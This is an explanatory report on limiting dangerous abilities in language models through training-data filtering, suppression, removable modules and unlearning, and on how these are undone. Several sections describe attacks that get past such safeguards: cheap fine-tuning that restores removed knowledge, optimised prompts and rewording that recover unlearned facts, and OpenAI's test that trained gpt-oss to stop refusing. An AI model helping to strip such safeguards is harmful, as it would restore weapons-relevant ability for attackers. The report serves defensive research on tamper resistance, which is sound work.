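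At the largest model size, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the drop on viral proteins. The filter made almost no difference for some other families, a gap that an average can hide and that is enough for an attacker.

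Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the ability in the largest model for less than $80 of computing time. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the data shortage that protects a text model. Encouragingly, the models learned little about a missing family from its relatives, so restricting access to the most dangerous sequences might do more good than filtering them out of each new model.

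### Leaving out words

A document filter has to keep or discard a nursing textbook as a whole. If it keeps the book, the model trains on the paragraph about viruses, and models can learn a good deal from such fragments. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents that contained occasional French phrases, and researchers found that it had learned some basic French.

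Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they instead tried to remove the models' ability in medicine while keeping their ability in biology.

Nobody had labelled individual words as medical or not, so Rathi and Radford had to produce the labels. They took an existing model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one theme. Claude picked out about 600 features related to medicine, and a token counted as medical if at least two of them responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that drew a weaker response, so that a whole phrase about inserting a catheter would count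 and not just the word "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over all the training text.

They then tried two ways of using the result. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. The training loss becomes, in outline,

*L* = −(1/*M*) × Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(token *t*, given the tokens before it)

where *m*ₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, and *M* is the number of other tokens. With removal, a blank placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. Removal leaves holes in the text but was the more effective of the two.

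Removing tokens slowed the largest model's learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold, measured by effective compute, while document filtering slowed it about 30-fold. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data in proportion, so computation grows with the square of size. By that rule, a model with 1.8 billion weights and a 7,000-fold slowdown predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model 84 times smaller, with about 20 million weights.

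The slowdown also grew with every increase in model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters, as a ceiling requires. As the models got larger, the ordinary ones improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When they answered ordinary health questions in their own words, they were right about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly, but scores in other subjects did not. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million weights, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did when both reduced medical ability by the same amount.

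Token filtering was also harder to undo. At the largest model size, an attacker fine-tuning on medical papers needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the ability after token filtering as after RMU, a standard unlearning method. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU. In all these cases, though, larger models took a smaller fraction of their original training computation to restore.

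A model ignorant of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it instead of making up answers, at least when the filtering removed individual tokens from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The models trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they kept answering ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford think these models only had to learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Models trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

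Filtering a subject out of the training data makes it hard to treat topics within that subject differently. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily have them refuse questions about one and pass questions about the other to a human expert.

Token filtering depends heavily on good labels. The best classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11 per cent of tokens. When Rathi and Radford added random errors, the slowdown shrank sharply, and the first few errors reduced it most. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious and training a larger model on the rest. That works only if the model can still learn enough biology, and in their tests the more aggressive filters made models somewhat worse at everything.

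### Training against the subject

Filtering doesn't train a model to be bad at the missing subject, and the model may still learn something about it from the remaining text. But the discarded documents show what the model should be bad at. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used those documents to push the model away from the subject during pretraining. They too chose medicine as the target, and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights.

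They first removed the most medical documents, up to a fifth of all the training text. From these they set aside the most medical quarter for suppression. Training then alternated between two kinds of step. Leaving out some details of the optimiser (the procedure that turns each measurement of error into a change in the weights), they are:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × ∇*L*(retained text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + *c* × η × ∇*L*(medical text)

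Here θ stands for the model's weights and η for the size of a normal step. The gradient, ∇*L*, is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. An ordinary step moves against the gradient and makes the model better at predicting the text, while a suppression step moves along the gradient and makes it worse. One suppression step followed every 50 ordinary steps and was five times as large as a normal step (three times for the largest model).

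This crude method tends to damage everything else a model knows when it is applied to a finished model, but during pretraining the ordinary training steps keep rebuilding the useful abilities. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six more elaborate ways of suppressing a subject and found that it gave the best trade-off.

An optimiser keeps a running record of past gradients, and each kind of step needs its own. When both kinds of step shared one record in a small model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, and the model was no harder to attack.

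To measure tamper resistance, Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. At the largest size, the model with document filtering alone needed 0.10 million. Unlearning raised this to 0.15 million and token filtering to 0.23 million. Suppression on top of document filtering raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for document filtering alone. At the smallest size, adding suppression raised the figure only threefold.

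General ability fell only slightly, with loss on ordinary web text 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Ability in biology fell more, as it did with every method, but less than it did under token filtering at that size.

Still, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010 per cent of the model's pretraining tokens. The papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack averaged roughly 6,000 tokens, so this amounts to about 350 papers, whereas filtering alone failed after fewer than 20.

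Suppression's advantage over token filtering also depends on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi let the attack run longer and used medical exam questions instead of papers as the measure, token filtering had caught up by the end. They suggest combining the two methods, which nobody had tried.

Labelling mistakes also do more harm with suppression than with filtering. The model never reads a biology paper that a filter wrongly discards, but if the same paper ends up in the suppression set, the model is trained to be bad at biology.

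### Confining the subject to a removable part

These methods produce only a limited version of the model, with no full-strength version for vaccine researchers and others who need one. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the model learn the subject but is meant to keep the knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can later remove. One training run then produces both a limited version and a full-strength one.

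Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Before training, they reserve a small share of the weights in every layer for the target domain. In their main experiment, they reserved one of each layer's 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word further.

The training procedure then treats each text according to how the developer has labelled it. For text known to belong to the target domain, it calculates updates for all the weights but applies only the updates to the reserved weights. For text known to be ordinary, it switches the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model in the normal way. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to get the limited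 version.

Most text is unlabelled, including any dangerous documents that a classifier has missed. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they respond most strongly to text on their subject, even when it has no label. Most of what the model learns from the missed documents is therefore stored in those weights rather than spread across the whole model.

Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-weight model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the ability to be removed. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked less than smaller ones, but even the largest was tiny.

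They then trained a model of 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the target, and compared it with two document filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, SGTM left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It slowed general learning by 5 or 6 per cent.

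SGTM was not much more resistant to attack than filtering. The model relearned biology after 92 million tokens with either SGTM or the broader filter, and after 85 million with the narrower filter. A model treated with the RMU unlearning method relearned it after 13 million.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. A developer might want a ceiling in the first three, although the text used for them came from ordinary published papers. Lisp stood in for a company's private code.

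When GRAM trains on virology, the virology modules always learn from it, and the shared part of the network learns from it only half the time. The developer can change this proportion. If the shared part learns more often, the full version is better at virology, but removing the module removes less of that ability. After training, the developer can switch each subject on or off separately, which gives 16 combinations. A hospital's version could include virology but not cybersecurity. Training five filtered models would have cost five times as much.

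At every size they tested, Roland and colleagues found that GRAM closely matched models trained on filtered data in what it kept and what it lost. GRAM did better when half the labels were missing. With the modules for the target subjects removed, its loss on those subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for document filtering. The GRAM model was still far from ignorant of those subjects, although in a small model much of that score reflects a general grasp of English.

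The attack was light, using about half a million tokens. GRAM withstood it about as well as filtering did, but the researchers expect that a more determined attacker could recover some of the ability from a model trained with either method. They also do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

Researchers have since used gradient routing on larger models, but to remove unintended behaviors. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments on models with up to 32 billion weights, but these added the removable parts after pretraining.

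Developers also have to keep removed modules from being restored, because switching a GRAM module back on fully restores the model's ability in that subject without any fine-tuning. A developer who releases the weights would have to delete the modules first. One who keeps the model on its own servers would have to guard the modules as closely as a full-strength model, because the modules and the rest of the model together make up the full-strength version.

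### The results side by side

| Method | Study | Largest model (weights) | Target domain | Effect before attack | Fine-tuning attack | Cost to retained abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Threat-related biology | Quiz score from 43% to 34–35%; about chance in a harder format | Still below the unfiltered model after 305 million tokens | Little or none |
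| Document filtering | Chen and colleagues | Not disclosed | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Quiz score from 33.7% to 30.8% | Not tested | No significant drop |
| Sequence filtering | Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Correlation for mutation effects down 0.124 | Full recovery for under $80 | Almost none |
| Token filtering | Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 7,000-fold slowdown, against about 30-fold for documents | 13 times the tokens needed after unlearning | Slight loss in biology |
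| Suppression with document filtering | Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Much higher loss on medical questions than with filtering alone | Recovery after 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million for filtering alone | Small in general, larger in biology |
| Removable part (SGTM) | Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology in Wikipedia | Higher loss on biology than with either filter | Recovery after 92 million tokens, the same as with broad filtering | 5–6% slower general learning |
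| Removable modules (GRAM) | Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | Close to filtering | About as resistant as filtering to 0.5 million tokens | Little or none |

The attack figures are comparable only within a study. Fine-tuning undid document filtering on its own after 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's work and after 85 to 92 million in Shilov and colleagues', while in O'Brien and colleagues' the filtering still held after 305 million. The subject probably explains part of the difference. Medicine turns up all over the web, so a document filter leaves a lot of it behind and an attacker has only a small gap to close. The measure matters too, because fine-tuning on medical papers quickly teaches a model how such papers sound, which lowers the loss before the model has learned much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the attack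 settings that worked fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. An attacker would search as well, so the high figures probably overstate how well the defence works.

All of the models are small. The largest model of known size in the table has less than a quarter as many weights as Muse Glimmer, Meta's laptop model. Most of the target domains are harmless stand-ins, chosen because small models can learn something about them and researchers can publish the results. The researchers measured success mainly by loss or quiz scores, though Maiwald and colleagues also tested predictions about proteins, and Rathi and Radford had a model grade written answers to health questions. Nobody tested whether a filtered model could help a person through a long project in the forbidden field, because models of this size could not do so even without a filter.

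The trends with size are mostly favourable. In every study that compared sizes, filtering removed relatively more ability from larger models, and suppression became harder to undo. These trends cover models of up to 5 billion weights, and there are reasons to expect problems in larger ones. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through a filter, which would shrink the benefit again. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the planting of harmful documents in training data, which found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A filter that misses one document in a thousand would then become less adequate as training sets grow.

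Labels become harder to get as well. In several of these studies, the researchers used a model far more capable than the one they were training to label text as medical or dangerous. The developer of a superintelligent assistant would not have a more capable model to use. Gradient routing can work with many labels missing, but somebody still has to recognise enough of the target domain to label some of it, and there would be no examples to label for a weapon that nobody has thought of yet.

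## Removing the ability from a finished model, and training it back

When a danger becomes known only after pretraining, as with the cryptographic attacks of 2026, the developer can repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage, with a better filter, or try to remove the ability from the finished model. Removing it, called unlearning, takes far less computation, and the developer can repeat it whenever the list of forbidden subjects grows. However, a model can still have an ability that it no longer shows after unlearning.

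### How RMU scrambles a subject

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer takes as its input. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's representations. If the representations halfway up the stack are useless, the prediction will be useless too.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, makes a model's internal representations useless for one subject. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it, along with the WMDP quiz, in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). An early version pushed the representations of dangerous text towards those of a novice, which the team estimated by comparing prompts that called the model a novice with prompts that called it an expert. RMU instead pushes the representations of dangerous text towards a random target. *Forget What Comes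 Next* (2026) describes RMU as still one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

The training minimises the sum of two terms:

*L* = *L*(forget) + α × *L*(retain)

*L*(forget) = average over target text of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* × *u*‖²

*L*(retain) = average over ordinary text of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

Here *h*(*t*) is the representation of token *t* at one chosen layer, and *h*₀(*t*) is its representation at that layer in the original model. The target lies along a fixed random direction *u*, at a distance set by *c*. The forget term is small when every token of a virology paper ends up near this same meaningless point. The retain term is small when the representations of ordinary text stay close to those in the original model. α sets the balance between the two terms.

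*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU cut a 7-billion-weight model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4 per cent to 29.9, close to chance, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. Scores in neighbouring subjects can fall much further than the MMLU average. Li and colleagues found that the early version of RMU barely changed scores in college biology but greatly reduced them in introductory virology, which medical students need.

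### What a little training brings back

Li and colleagues found that adjusting the weights of three layers was enough, so whatever the other layers had learned about biology remained. That alone makes it likely that the method hides knowledge more than it erases it, and several experiments support this.

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ten passages from the retain set, which contains none of the forbidden material. The biology score rose from 29.9 per cent to 61.6, close to the original 64.4. Ten harmless passages cannot have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology, so the answers must still have been in the weights. The team also raised the score to 64.7 per cent without changing any weights, by cancelling the disturbance that RMU causes inside the model.

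For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model to refuse dangerous questions. After training on the same ten passages, that copy scored 57.0 per cent, slightly less than the RMU model. In this test, unlearning was no harder to undo than an ordinary restriction on use.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on this second set. Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning looks more robust when researchers remove facts they taught the model by fine-tuning, as many tests do, than when they try to remove what it learned in pretraining.

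*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that later training easily reverses RMU because RMU acts largely on the few main directions along which a model's representations vary a great deal. The paper proposes a variant that pushes representations only along the many minor directions, where they vary only slightly.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

If fine-tuning is the threat, a developer can include fine-tuning in the training of the safeguard. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR on this principle. It starts from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. At each step, TAR copies the model, runs a short simulated attack on the copy, and measures how much of the forbidden ability the attack has restored. It then adjusts the original so that the same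 attack would restore less. In outline, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average over simulated attacks of *L*(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × *L*(retain, θ)

The first loss is low when the attacked copy is still bad at the target domain, and the second is low when the original model is still good at everything else. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each loss counts. Calculating exactly how a change to the original would affect the attacked copy is impractical, so TAR finds the change that would lower the first loss on the copy and applies it to the original.

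The choice of the first loss mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, it learned to make them rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Training the model to make the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, holding the attacker back for the whole simulated attack. The team then tested the safeguard against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

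TAR has done less well in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison with data filtering because it was resource-intensive and delicate. They cite two outside evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and the protected models became less fluent and worse at unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues observe that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps for any of them. Filtering held for 10,000 steps, but its inventors ran that test themselves. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and concluded that the current defences added after pretraining were largely unsuccessful.

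SEAM, a successor to TAR, tries to arrange the weights so that any step towards the harmful material also reduces general competence, which should leave an attacker with a broken model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested SEAM and TAR as ways of making refusals permanent. Using simple attacks without fine-tuning, they got the protected models to comply with between 16 and 96 per cent of harmful requests, usually up from below 10 per cent. TAR held up better than SEAM. Neither model had lost its harmful knowledge, so the result does not show how tamper-resistant unlearning would fare, but it does show that a defence trained against one kind of attack may do little against another. An attacker's superintelligent assistant would presumably be good at finding kinds of attack that the defence was not trained against.

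### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

In distillation, a developer applies unlearning to a model as usual, then trains a second model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the first one's predictions on ordinary text. The second model does not pick up knowledge that remains in the first model's weights but never shows in its output, so an attacker who fine-tunes it has to teach the subject from the beginning, much as with a filtered model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that this makes unlearning considerably harder to reverse.

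Training a new model to imitate the unlearned one takes far more computation than unlearning alone, so the developer loses much of what made unlearning attractive. The method still needs far fewer labels than filtering, because unlearning requires only a sample of dangerous text, while a filter has to judge every document. If the unlearned model's predictions still reveal something about virology, the new model can learn it from them.

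### Two methods from 2026

Unlearning one subject damages neighbouring subjects because they share representations. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) tries to avoid this by running harmless questions from the same field through the model, such as questions about patching software, and recording which directions the representations take. The method then allows changes to the weights only at right angles to those directions. In the layers Ronchetti chose, the harmless questions took up about 8 per cent of the available dimensions, which left plenty of room for those changes.

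On a model with 4 billion weights, compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5 per cent to 3.9, and the model still answered every matching harmless request. Its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions hardly changed, from 49.3 per cent to 48.0. The method had made the model more likely to refuse but removed little of its knowledge, as Ronchetti also says. It had almost no effect on another model that almost never refused anything beforehand, which supports this interpretation. The paper also reports that 100 steps of fine-tuning did not restore the lost WMDP score, but only about one percentage point had been lost. On the one model whose WMDP score fell a long way, to about 28 per cent, the MMLU score also fell, from 52 per cent to 32.

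Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, restrict access to the ability instead of removing it. Their method, token inoculation, continues pretraining a finished model on text with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company never inserts the marker in normal service, so users get refusals. A user who typed the marker into the prompt got slightly more refusals than one who did not.

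The largest model in the main test, with 14 billion weights, fell from 79.2 per cent to 17.9 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. The final score is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Its average on a set of general and biological exam subjects fell from 79.7 to 74.2. Training the model only to refuse lowered that average to 47.9, because the refusals spread to harmless questions. Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the marked answers were correct, and found that models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only what they should. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on filtered documents had trouble telling forbidden questions from ordinary ones.

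Lee and colleagues warn that an RMU model's wrong answers can still contain dangerous facts, which a multiple-choice quiz cannot detect. When they asked open questions, the RMU model got 91 per cent of the dangerous ones wrong and almost never refused. But at least one of three AI judges rated 13.8 per cent of its answers as containing usable detail about procedures, quantities or materials, compared with 6.9 per cent with token inoculation.

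Token inoculation is a fairly good use restriction, but it leaves the full ability in the weights behind the marker. Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps control of the weights, and their method isn't meant to stop an attacker who has them.

### What an attack costs

For someone who does have the weights, the computing cost of fine-tuning is easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. The attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 300 million tokens on 6.9 billion weights:

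6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A modern GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI models, might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that speed, it would finish the attack in about 31,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the attack would cost less than $30. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that attacks of this size cost tens of dollars.

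For a model with a trillion weights, training on the same 300 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 1,250 hours on one GPU. The attacker would have to rent many GPUs because the model does not fit on one, but 100 of them would finish in half a day for about $4,000. If the developer pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens, the attack takes about 0.0015 per cent as much computation as the pretraining. No plausible increase in model size would put this attack out of reach of a determined group.

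The remaining obstacles to restoring the ability are data and expertise. These offer little protection for an unlearned model, since ten harmless passages may be enough to bring the ability back. A filtered or distilled model has to learn the subject properly, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether finding the material is a serious obstacle.

A capable AI could make the training material needed to restore the ability much cheaper. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, writing 300 million tokens of lessons and exercises would cost $3,000, compared with the more than $200,000 that the WMDP team spent. However, the AI that writes them has to know the subject, and anyone with free use of such an AI has no need to restore the ability in another. The more worrying cases are those in which an attacker can get only partial help. The attacker might collect innocent-looking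 pieces from a model whose use restrictions block only the obviously dangerous requests, or have the limited assistant itself turn published papers into exercises. With a superintelligent assistant, the attacker might not need to know how to fine-tune a model either. The ceiling would then depend on a use restriction, namely the assistant's refusal to help remove it.

This works best for known weapons. For a novel one, there would be no papers to turn into lessons.

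### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI attacked its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an opponent with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods on the larger version, which has about 120 billion weights.

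The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general ability did not suffer. They then trained it to search the web while working on specialist biology questions. To create some of the training data, OpenAI's o3 model inserted mistakes into published laboratory procedures, and gpt-oss learned to find them. The team says a novice probably could not have assembled some of these datasets.

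The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, the two were about level. The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. The extra training made almost no difference in cybersecurity, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below that threshold.

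This does not show that fine-tuning is harmless. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding web search, so the model already had much of the ability the team was looking for, with no real ceiling on it. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before pretraining, but a comparison with a model trained without that cut showed no substantial effect. Wallace and colleagues say that putting the filtered documents back might have produced further gains, but they did not test this.

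The reassuring result also came from a mid-2025 model that was too weak to be very dangerous even at its worst, so a developer cannot count on the same result for a much stronger one. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach the High threshold if progress continues. *TamperBench* has since covered many more models, but it uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas OpenAI built an attack specifically for its test.

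### With the weights, with a fine-tuning service, or with only a prompt

Many attackers will never have the model's weights, but some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. The customer uploads examples and gets access to a modified copy. The company can inspect the examples, test the copy and keep its classifiers running, which it can't do with a downloaded model. Li and colleagues also suggested running unlearning again on every customised copy before the customer can use it.

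Inspecting the examples offers limited protection. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found, as Łucki and colleagues did, that training on unrelated data almost completely restores what RMU had suppressed. An attacker could therefore upload only innocuous examples, and a hospital training the model to write notes in its house style might restore the forbidden virology by accident. Casper and colleagues also list detecting disguised harmful examples as an unsolved problem. The company can undo accidental restoration like the hospital's if it repeats the unlearning every time the model is trained further and accepts some loss of ability with each round.

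Li and colleagues designed RMU to withstand an attacker who can only type prompts. In their test, an automated search for a jailbreak, which had needed fewer than 50 steps against the original model, still produced gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps and seven hours. But Łucki and colleagues adapted the same kind of search to RMU and found text that raised the biology score from 29.9 per cent to 53.9. They needed the model's weights to find this text, but anyone could then have pasted it into a prompt. Without needing the weights, Doshi and Stickland raised accuracy on the unlearned material more than tenfold in some cases by rewording the questions or putting a few solved examples in front of them.

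Unlearning is still useful when a company keeps the model on its own servers. Prompts alone recovered only part of the removed knowledge, and a classifier can catch some of what they recover. This protection ends if somebody steals the weights or the company publishes them.

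## Whether general intelligence restores the missing ability

An attacker might not need to fine-tune a superintelligent assistant to restore a missing ability. The assistant could learn the subject itself by reasoning from what it already knows, looking the subject up or running experiments. If it can do this easily, capability ceilings will work only on weaker models, which don't need them.

### Can ability be divided?

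People invented every existing weapon before any textbook described it. They did so with general intelligence, the ordinary science of their day and time to experiment. A system with more intelligence and better science could presumably do the same faster.

Bostrom made a version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called limiting an AI's intellectual faculties or the information it receives "stunting", and thought it faced a dilemma. An AI that is stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one that is stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software. He also doubted that a superintelligence would be safe if it knew only about a narrow field, such as petroleum engineering or peptide chemistry. Readers can conclude different things from the same fact depending on what else they know, so no fact belongs strictly to one topic. For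 example, data on peptides contain clues about the instruments chemists used to collect them, and so about the technology of the society that built them.

Bostrom had in mind an AI that might itself be hostile, while an assistant with a ceiling could be perfectly well behaved and face pressure only from its user. But his point about inference applies even more strongly to the assistant, because a ceiling removes one field and leaves everything around it, whereas he imagined removing everything except one field.

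The engineer Eric Drexler took the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). People use "intelligence" for both the capacity to learn, as in a bright child, and the competence that learning produces, as in an elderly specialist. Drexler argued that software developers can separate the two, because the training process does the learning and the finished product can be a service that does one bounded job. He pictured superintelligence as a large collection of such services, in which a society could have superhuman medicine and engineering without ever building the service that designs weapons.

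Drexler's argument fits today's assistants poorly because they are general-purpose and can learn a lot within a single conversation. His collection of services also includes some that develop new services, so somebody could request the missing one.

The evidence is mixed. Token filtering slowed the learning of medicine more in larger models than in smaller ones, which suggests that a gap in the training data does not close by itself as models grow. But those models were tiny and were tested on how well they predicted text, so they had no chance to reason their way to an answer. On the other hand, a model that is good at one thing is usually good at most others, which is why Anthropic can condense a model's results on dozens of benchmarks into one index of general capability. But these correlations come from models trained on nearly everything, and they may not hold for a model whose developers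 deliberately left a subject out of its training data.

I doubt either side would deny that a sufficiently intelligent system could rebuild a missing speciality eventually.

The disagreement is about how much time, data and equipment a superintelligent assistant would need to recover the missing ability. A ceiling is worth having if getting around it would take an attacker a year and a visible laboratory, but not if it would take ten minutes.

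### Joining up the facts that remain

The easiest way for a model to regain the ability would be to infer the missing knowledge from related, harmless facts. This could involve out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts scattered across the training data when none of them is in the prompt. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of reasoning in *Connecting the Dots*, partly to find out whether a model could piece together knowledge that its developers had censored.

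"Connecting the Dots" fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a number. Afterwards the models could often identify the numbered city as Paris and answer questions about it. Models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could tell whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could write down its definition. They did all this without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in GPT-3.5 and when the hidden pattern was complicated.

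The Paris result is less alarming than it looks because both models already contained a great deal of information about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. A model with a capability ceiling would lack the information to attach the label to.

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans (2024) found a sharper limit in *The Two-Hop Curse*. They taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. Asked where the person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but they could combine the two facts if allowed to write out the steps.

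Current assistants write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so this limit does much less to keep a capability ceiling in place than it would have in 2023.

A filter that judges one document at a time cannot prevent such inferences. Ten thousand harmless facts make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, and no developer could check them all for dangerous combinations. However, reasoning works better for principles than for details. A chemist who understands a reaction can often predict roughly what will happen, but may still need an experiment to find the temperature that works, though looking it up is easier if somebody has already published it.

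### Looking it up

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did almost as well as unfiltered ones when the prompt contained the abstract of the relevant paper. A modern assistant can read far more than an abstract. Claude Opus 5.5 accepts a million tokens at a time (三村, 2026, *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*), enough for more than 160 papers of about 6,000 tokens each. A superintelligent assistant would presumably get more out of those papers than the filtered models, which had 6.9 billion weights, could.

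A company could stop its assistant from searching for forbidden material and from reading it when a user pastes it in. But this is a use restriction, and a program that can recognise dangerous virology in what the assistant reads could probably also recognise it in what the assistant writes. Even with such a program, the ceiling would still help, because it would force an attacker to supply a great deal of material, and a monitor is more likely to notice a hundred papers on one sensitive subject than a single well-disguised question.

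This problem was one of the reasons Anthropic gave up filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, explained the decision in a public post in 2026. Wei granted that filtering was appealing because nobody could jailbreak or steal knowledge a model did not have. But removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved those results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He expected filtering to become weaker still as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

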